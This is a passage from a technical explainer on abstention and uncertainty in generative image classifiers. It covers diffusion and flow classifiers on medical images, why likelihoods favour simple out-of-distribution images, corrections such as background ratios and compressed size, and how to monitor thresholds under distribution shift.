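| | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, all images | 94.8% | 85.0% |
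| Stable Diffusion, 45% most uncertain removed | 100% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion, on the removed images | 88% | 73% |
| Best ordinary network, all images | 95.9% | 91.6% |

The third row follows from the first two. Out of 100 skin lesions, the classifier gets 5.2 wrong, all among the 45 it declines, so it would have been right on 39.8 of those 45, or 88%. Out of 100 X-rays, it gets 15 wrong, about 2.75 among the 55 it answers and 12.25 among the 45 it declines. The skin-lesion test set had about 1,020 images, so the 100% accuracy on answered images is based on roughly 560 answers. With no errors among them, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.53%.

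The score in this experiment is disagreement among noise draws, not the ELBO. Each vote records only which class has the smaller error, so if an unusual image doubled the error under both classes, no vote would change. Like the class posterior, the vote share can reveal ambiguity between classes, but the votes can still agree on an image from outside the training distribution.

The comparison is uneven because the ordinary networks were not allowed to abstain. The best one on X-rays, a ResNet-50, made 8.4 errors per 100 images. To reach 95% accuracy at 55% coverage, it would need only 67% of its errors to fall among the 45% of images with the lowest confidence scores. Declining images at random would remove 45% of its errors, while declining them by Stable Diffusion's score removed 82% of Stable Diffusion's errors. The ResNet-50 could therefore match the diffusion classifier on X-rays with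 a much weaker score. On skin lesions, the best ordinary network would need all its errors to fall among the declined 45%.

The diffusion classifier is also slow, taking 3.72 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, classifying the roughly 2,040 X-rays in the test set takes about two hours.

*MedSymmFlow* (Caetano, Abdi and colleagues, 2025) classifies an image without computing an ELBO for each class. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion, to turn the image into a predicted colour. Each class has its own colour. The class colour nearest the prediction determines the class, and its distance from the prediction measures uncertainty.

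Abstaining raised accuracy on chest X-rays and retina photographs, but on high-resolution skin images accuracy began to fall when too many were removed. Caetano and colleagues explain that the filter was also discarding confident, correct predictions. This is only part of the explanation, because accuracy falls only if the discarded answers are right more often than those that remain, so some of the classifier's most confident answers must have been wrong. Caetano and colleagues too report the ordinary networks only at full coverage, with no abstentions, where the best of them was right on 96.1% of the chest X-rays, compared with 89.4% for the high-resolution flow model.

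*Joint Flow Matching* (McAlister and Szymanski, 2026) describes a similar design that gives well-calibrated class probabilities without any correction after training, but calibration alone does not show that the model would abstain well.

### Evidence that includes the prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use a diffusion model to estimate a log probability and threshold it. Their score is the joint probability of an input and the prediction made for it by a separate network:

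$$\log p(x, \hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y \mid x).$$

Most of the tasks involve predicting physical quantities, such as fluid flow or humidity. On a mixture of fluid-flow problems, total evidence alone did not track prediction error. One family of flows had the highest evidence but large errors. The joint score detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.992. These results suggest that evidence about the input can be inadequate when the difficulty lies in the task.

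They also tested the joint score on CIFAR-10, after removing 90% of the trucks from the training data. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the score. Cats, for example, had low scores, and the classifier was right on fewer than 60% of them.

However, this result does not show how much the evidence itself contributes. Raonić and colleagues give the diffusion model a label by adding a channel to the image and filling each pixel of that channel with a class drawn at random from the classifier's softmax probabilities. When the classifier is unsure, the channel is a mixture of labels, which lowers the joint score. The score therefore already includes the information in the softmax response, and the main experiments on images do not compare it with the softmax response alone.

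*SAFe* (2026) describes a system that labels the parts of an image. It fits a normalizing flow to a network's internal features, then uses the posterior to classify and the total evidence of the features to flag anomalies. Mukhoti and colleagues also recommended separating the two signals in this way, but with one Gaussian per class instead of a flow.

### Evidence and softmax at equal coverage

*Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) directly compares evidence with softmax response, though on network traffic rather than images. It tests thresholds on the log-likelihood under a Gaussian mixture and on the softmax probability. It measures performance with macro F1, the average across classes of a score that penalises both false labels and missed cases. At a macro F1 of 0.9 or more, the likelihood threshold mostly gave higher coverage.

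The softmax thresholds in that comparison ranged from 0.4 to 0.99. For one of the networks, macro F1 reached only 0.9 at the strictest threshold, because many wrong answers had probabilities above 0.99. Higher thresholds might have removed some of these, so the comparison may understate how well the softmax response can perform. *ShiftGuard* (2026) examines abstention on images, but it uses softmax confidence and feature distance as scores, not evidence.

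Wang and colleagues' curves are the closest counterpart for images, since both classifiers could abstain. The curves support using a generative model's distance score to reject foreign images. For ambiguous images, the attack results of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma favour using the output probabilities, and Favero and colleagues' results support using disagreement among noise draws. The evidence for using the ELBO to catch mistakes on genuine images still comes mainly from the count-based digit models.

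A diffusion classifier like that of Favero and colleagues already produces most of the data needed for a better test. From the same 501 errors per class, one could compute the vote share, the difference in average error between the classes, and a properly weighted estimate of the total evidence. One could then plot risk-coverage curves for these scores beside the curve for the ResNet-50's softmax response on the same X-rays. The test should also use the evidence to reject the ResNet-50's predictions, to separate the effect of the score from that of the classifier.

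## When high evidence misleads

Abstaining when the ELBO is low works only if familiar images score higher than unfamiliar ones, which is not always true. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher log likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

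The paper gives scores in bits per colour value, where lower means more probable. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, this makes the house numbers more probable by about 2,290 nats. A second model, trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing, gave clothing 2.958 and handwritten digits 1.833. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. With Glow, the reversal lasted throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

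The reversal goes only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images higher. Glazunov and Zarras found a similar asymmetry with VAEs, using evidence averaged over many sampled versions of each model. This score separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.9998 when the VAE was trained on digits, but only 0.40, worse than guessing, when it was trained on clothing. Digits were the favorable training set in that pair, but images simpler than digits could still fool a digit classifier.

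### Simple images need fewer nats

Suppose a model treats an image as 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Training data that fit this description have an average log density of −1.42 nats per value. Data from another source with the same mean but half the variance average −1.17, because their values lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest. The difference of 0.25 nats per value adds up to 768 nats per image.

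Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximation of this kind for a restricted version of Glow. It fits their data because the house-number images have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 and a variance 11% to 21% lower in each colour channel. As a check, they greyed the images by moving every pixel towards the middle of the scale, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per colour value.

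Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, linked the effect to file size. They averaged the pixels of random noise images in increasingly large blocks and found that the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Across 12 datasets, the log likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image. File size alone would have detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the models did.

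The count models for digits could have the same weakness. Suppose a style of the digit 1 has 30 stroke pixels that are on with probability 0.8, and the other 482 pixels are on with probability 0.01. A style of the digit 8 has 112 stroke pixels and the same probabilities. Typical images of the two styles have log probabilities of about −42 and −78 nats, respectively. A blank image has a log probability of −53 nats under the style of 1, so a classifier with a threshold low enough to accept a typical 8 also accepts a blank image and labels it 1.

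### The most probable image is not a typical one

In high dimensions, a model can give house numbers a high density yet never generate any, because the chance of generating a kind of image also depends on how many such images there are. Suppose an image has 512 independent pixels, each on with probability 0.1. The most probable single image is blank, with a log probability of −54 nats. A typical image has about 51 pixels on and a log probability of −166 nats. The blank image still almost never appears, because there is only one blank image and vastly more images with about 51 pixels on.

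The density of a standard normal distribution peaks at the centre, but when the number of dimensions $D$ is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from it. A threshold that rejects only low densities therefore accepts inputs near the centre, even though the model rarely generates samples there.

### Densities depend on the encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, add a problem that would remain even if a model matched the true distribution exactly. For continuous data, a density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes it. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible re-expression of a single number $x$, then

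$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so dark pixels are rare. If the file stores the same pixels as $z = x^2$, the density of $z$ is $2x/(2x) = 1$ everywhere, and dark pixels no longer stand out. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some re-expression of the data can produce almost any ranking of images by density. Cameras and image software also transform pixel values, for purposes other than making densities meaningful.

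This result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary pixel values mislead on any particular task. The class posterior is unaffected because the factor $|f'(x)|$ is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. Stretching does not affect count models either, since they assign probabilities to discrete outcomes, but someone still has to choose those outcomes. For example, rounding the pattern weights differently in the hierarchical digit model could change which digits look improbable.

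### Why success on digits does not carry over

Modelling each class separately might help, since a good classifier has to learn what distinguishes the classes. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested this with class-conditional versions of Glow in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. Their best models reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10.

An image's class contributes little to its likelihood. With ten equally common classes, knowing the class can improve the average log likelihood by at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, while the log likelihood of a photograph is in the thousands. Training for likelihood alone therefore does little to make the model separate the classes. On CIFAR-10, the model trained this way had the best density estimates but only 56.8% accuracy.

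A classifier can be confident even when the gap in evidence between classes is small. A lead of 13.8 nats over each of the other nine classes is enough for a posterior of 0.99999. (The paper gives about 6, which is the same lead in base-10 logarithms.) Evidence varies by far more than that between photographs, so an image's evidence under the wrong class doesn't look unusual. The evidence under the predicted class is therefore a poor way to detect a wrong prediction.

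Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of correctly classified images from different classes in gradual steps. These blends are ambiguous and unlike anything in the training set, so a good evidence threshold should reject them. On MNIST, every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs. The same threshold rejected 21.4% of real CIFAR-10 test images.

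To find out why, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blended images now scored as high as they had on CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the cause must be the background detail, which has nothing to do with the class. The original MNIST images have almost no such detail, which is a strong reason not to expect the steep accuracy gains from the digit experiments to carry over to photographs.

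### Corrections and what each assumes

If the background dominates the evidence, one can try to divide it out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on the same images after replacing randomly chosen pixels with random values. The noise destroys the objects but leaves the broad statistics of the background. The score is

$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

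The likelihood ratio works if both models describe the background equally well, because the background's contribution then cancels. The amount of noise needs tuning, which Ren and colleagues did on a further set of foreign images. *Resultant* (2024) points out that, on average, the ratio separates the two groups better than plain likelihood only if the background model itself gives higher likelihoods to the foreign images.

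Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with a standard image compressor. Their score is the negative log likelihood minus the compressed size, both in bits per colour value, and high scores indicate foreign images. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets the compressed size as an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* treats both corrections as versions of the density ratio from the discussion of foreign images, with different stand-ins for $p_{\text{out}}$. Each correction therefore works only to the extent that its stand-in resembles the foreign images that arrive.

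A typicality test applies the high-dimensional argument directly, rejecting images whose evidence is unusually high as well as those whose evidence is low. It was designed for batches, whose average log likelihood varies much less than a single image's. If used for abstention, it would reject some of the highest-scoring digits, which the 2023 count model always classified correctly. Le Lan and Dinh show that re-expressing the data can make this test fail too.

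*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) uses the looseness of the bound as a signal. For each image, the method starts from the VAE encoder's $q$, optimises it for that image alone while keeping the decoder fixed, and records how much the ELBO rises. This rise, the regret, should be small for familiar images, because training has already fitted the encoder to them, and large for unfamiliar ones. The method requires a separate optimisation for every test image. It also relies on the encoder being imperfect, so it gives no signal in a count model that computes the best $q$ exactly, where the regret is zero for every image.

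Researchers also hoped early on that averaging over several models would help. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five independently trained models and got nearly the same result as with one. Glazunov and Zarras sampled 200 decoders from an approximate posterior over the network's weights and found that the average likelihood worked poorly. Their best score was the standard deviation of the log likelihood across decoders. This score works only if the decoders give similar likelihoods for familiar images and more varied ones for unfamiliar images, which depends on how the decoders are sampled. With the sampling method that needed the least compute, the score's AUROC fell to 0.20 when a model trained on clothing was shown digits.

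The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers:

| Correction | Model | Plain evidence | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Compressed size | Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.161 | 0.876 |
| Typicality, single images | VAE, 200 decoders | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| Disagreement between decoders | VAE, 200 decoders | 0.604 | 0.925 |

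The rows come from different experiments, and the AUROC of a VAE's plain evidence ranges from 0.161 to 0.604, so small differences between corrections mean little. House numbers are an easy case for a correction based on simplicity. When Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, the compressed-size score reached 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. It lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589 on small ImageNet photographs with PixelCNN++. Xiao and colleagues found that the ratio and compressed-size scores worked poorly on VAEs, whose likelihoods differ less between datasets.

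No correction since then has fully solved the problem. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the background ratio as a partial solution, because someone has to identify the background statistics and train a model for them. Some recent systems avoid pixel evidence. The medical diffusion classifier from Favero's team relies on votes between classes, and *SAFe* computes evidence from a network's features. The corrections also address only foreign images, and the experiments above do not test whether a corrected score ranks a classifier's mistakes on genuine images better than the plain ELBO does.

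### A threshold set on old data

Foreign images are an extreme case of distribution shift. A milder shift can also make a threshold unreliable, because the risk guarantees described earlier hold only if new images come from the same distribution as the validation images.

Suppose a classifier matches the median-split results in *From pixels to planning* on 1,000 digits, with one error above the ELBO threshold and 48 below. Suppose also that the ELBOs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and that a new scanner raises every ELBO by 2 nats without changing any predictions. The digits keep the same ranking, but the old threshold is now too low, so coverage rises from 50% to 84%. If the errors in the lower half were spread evenly, about 34 of the 841 accepted answers are now wrong, and selective risk has risen from 0.2% to 4.0%.

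A scanner's fading lamp or dirty lens could raise the evidence while making images harder to read. Greying images raised their likelihood in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, and blurring removes the fine detail that takes the most nats to encode. Added noise would instead lower the evidence and make the classifier abstain on images it could classify.

### Confidence against feature distance

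*ShiftGuard*, a November 2026 study, is named after this problem but does not test shifted images. It carefully compares scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its classifier, a ResNet-18, made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The distance score measures how far an image's internal features are from the average for the predicted class, after rescaling each feature. This score ranks images exactly as the log evidence of the predicted class would under a crude Gaussian model of the features that uses the same spread for every class.

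| Score | AUROC for detecting errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Coverage with risk certified below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 34 | 80.6% |

The last column uses 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold. With 250 images, softmax response and entropy could still certify about 71% coverage, but distance and the three-way combination could not certify any.

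Surprisingly, adding distance to the other two scores made the ranking worse. The combination was a logistic regression, the method suggested earlier for merging the evidence gap with total evidence. *ShiftGuard* suggests, without testing this, that softmax probabilities crowd so closely together near 1 that a little noise from the distance can reorder the most confident predictions. The log evidence gap is less crowded and may combine better, but anyone fitting such a regression should check on fresh images that it beats the gap alone. The results come from one training run, and a more flexible distance might have done better.

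### Where generative classifiers held up better

Li and colleagues present the opposing evidence in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks, using both familiar data and shifted data, which came from either a new source or the group on which the classifier did worst.

| Benchmark | Standard, familiar | Generative, familiar | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
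|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Hospital slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better after every shift, though on the comments it scored almost 11 points lower on familiar data. On CelebA, a standard network trained with equal numbers of examples from each class scored 68.9%, within half a point of the generative classifier. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training objective. A standard network can fit most examples using a shortcut, such as the water behind a waterbird, and then learns little more from them, whereas a generative model has to account for the bird as well.

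They also show that generative classifiers don't always have this advantage. In a simulation with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many noisy features, a simple generative classifier ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. They conclude that neither approach is best for all data.

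These accuracies, measured without abstention, are compatible with the failures above. A complicated background raises or lowers the scores of all classes by similar amounts, so it has little effect on which class the classifier picks. But it can still move the image's ELBO across the abstention threshold. A generative classifier can therefore be the more accurate one under a shift even when its ELBO is useless for deciding when to abstain.

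### Signs of trouble and what to do

The problem shows up first in the risk-coverage curve. If accuracy stops rising, or falls, as the threshold is raised, some of the highest-scoring answers are wrong and someone should inspect them, though a drop at very low coverage may be chance. If the images are mislabelled, the labels should be corrected. If they are blank or faded, their evidence is high because they are simple. If they are ambiguous, the classifier should rank images by the posterior or the evidence gap, and use the evidence only with a low cutoff to reject strange inputs.

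Correlating the ELBO with average brightness, the share of background pixels and compressed file size across the validation images shows whether it favours simple images. Some correlation is normal, because even a good model needs fewer nats to encode simple images. A more useful test is whether low ELBOs still predict errors among images of similar file size. If they don't, the threshold is mostly selecting images by file size. Correcting the ELBO for compressed size or a background model's log likelihood may help, but the new score needs its own threshold and risk-coverage curve.

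Rejections are harder to interpret when the classifier labeled most of the rejected images correctly. Comparing the error rates on the two sides of the threshold helps. With the median split on digits, the error rate was 9.6% for rejected images and 0.2% for accepted ones, so the score was informative but the threshold was strict. A lower threshold would recover many correct answers but also accept more errors, as the curve shows. If the two rates are similar, no threshold will help and the score should be dropped. In either case, it is worth checking whether the rejected images come mainly from one class, one writer or one group of patients.

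Coverage is the only one of these quantities that a user can monitor without labels. If a threshold accepted 50% of a large validation set, it should accept about 45% to 55% of a batch of 1,000 new images, barring rare chance. A share outside that range means that the images or the equipment have changed. Moving the threshold until coverage returns to 50% restores the workload, but restoring the guarantee requires labelling a random sample of recent images and using it to reset the threshold. A smaller sample is worth labelling occasionally even when coverage is steady, because images can become harder to classify without their ELBOs changing.
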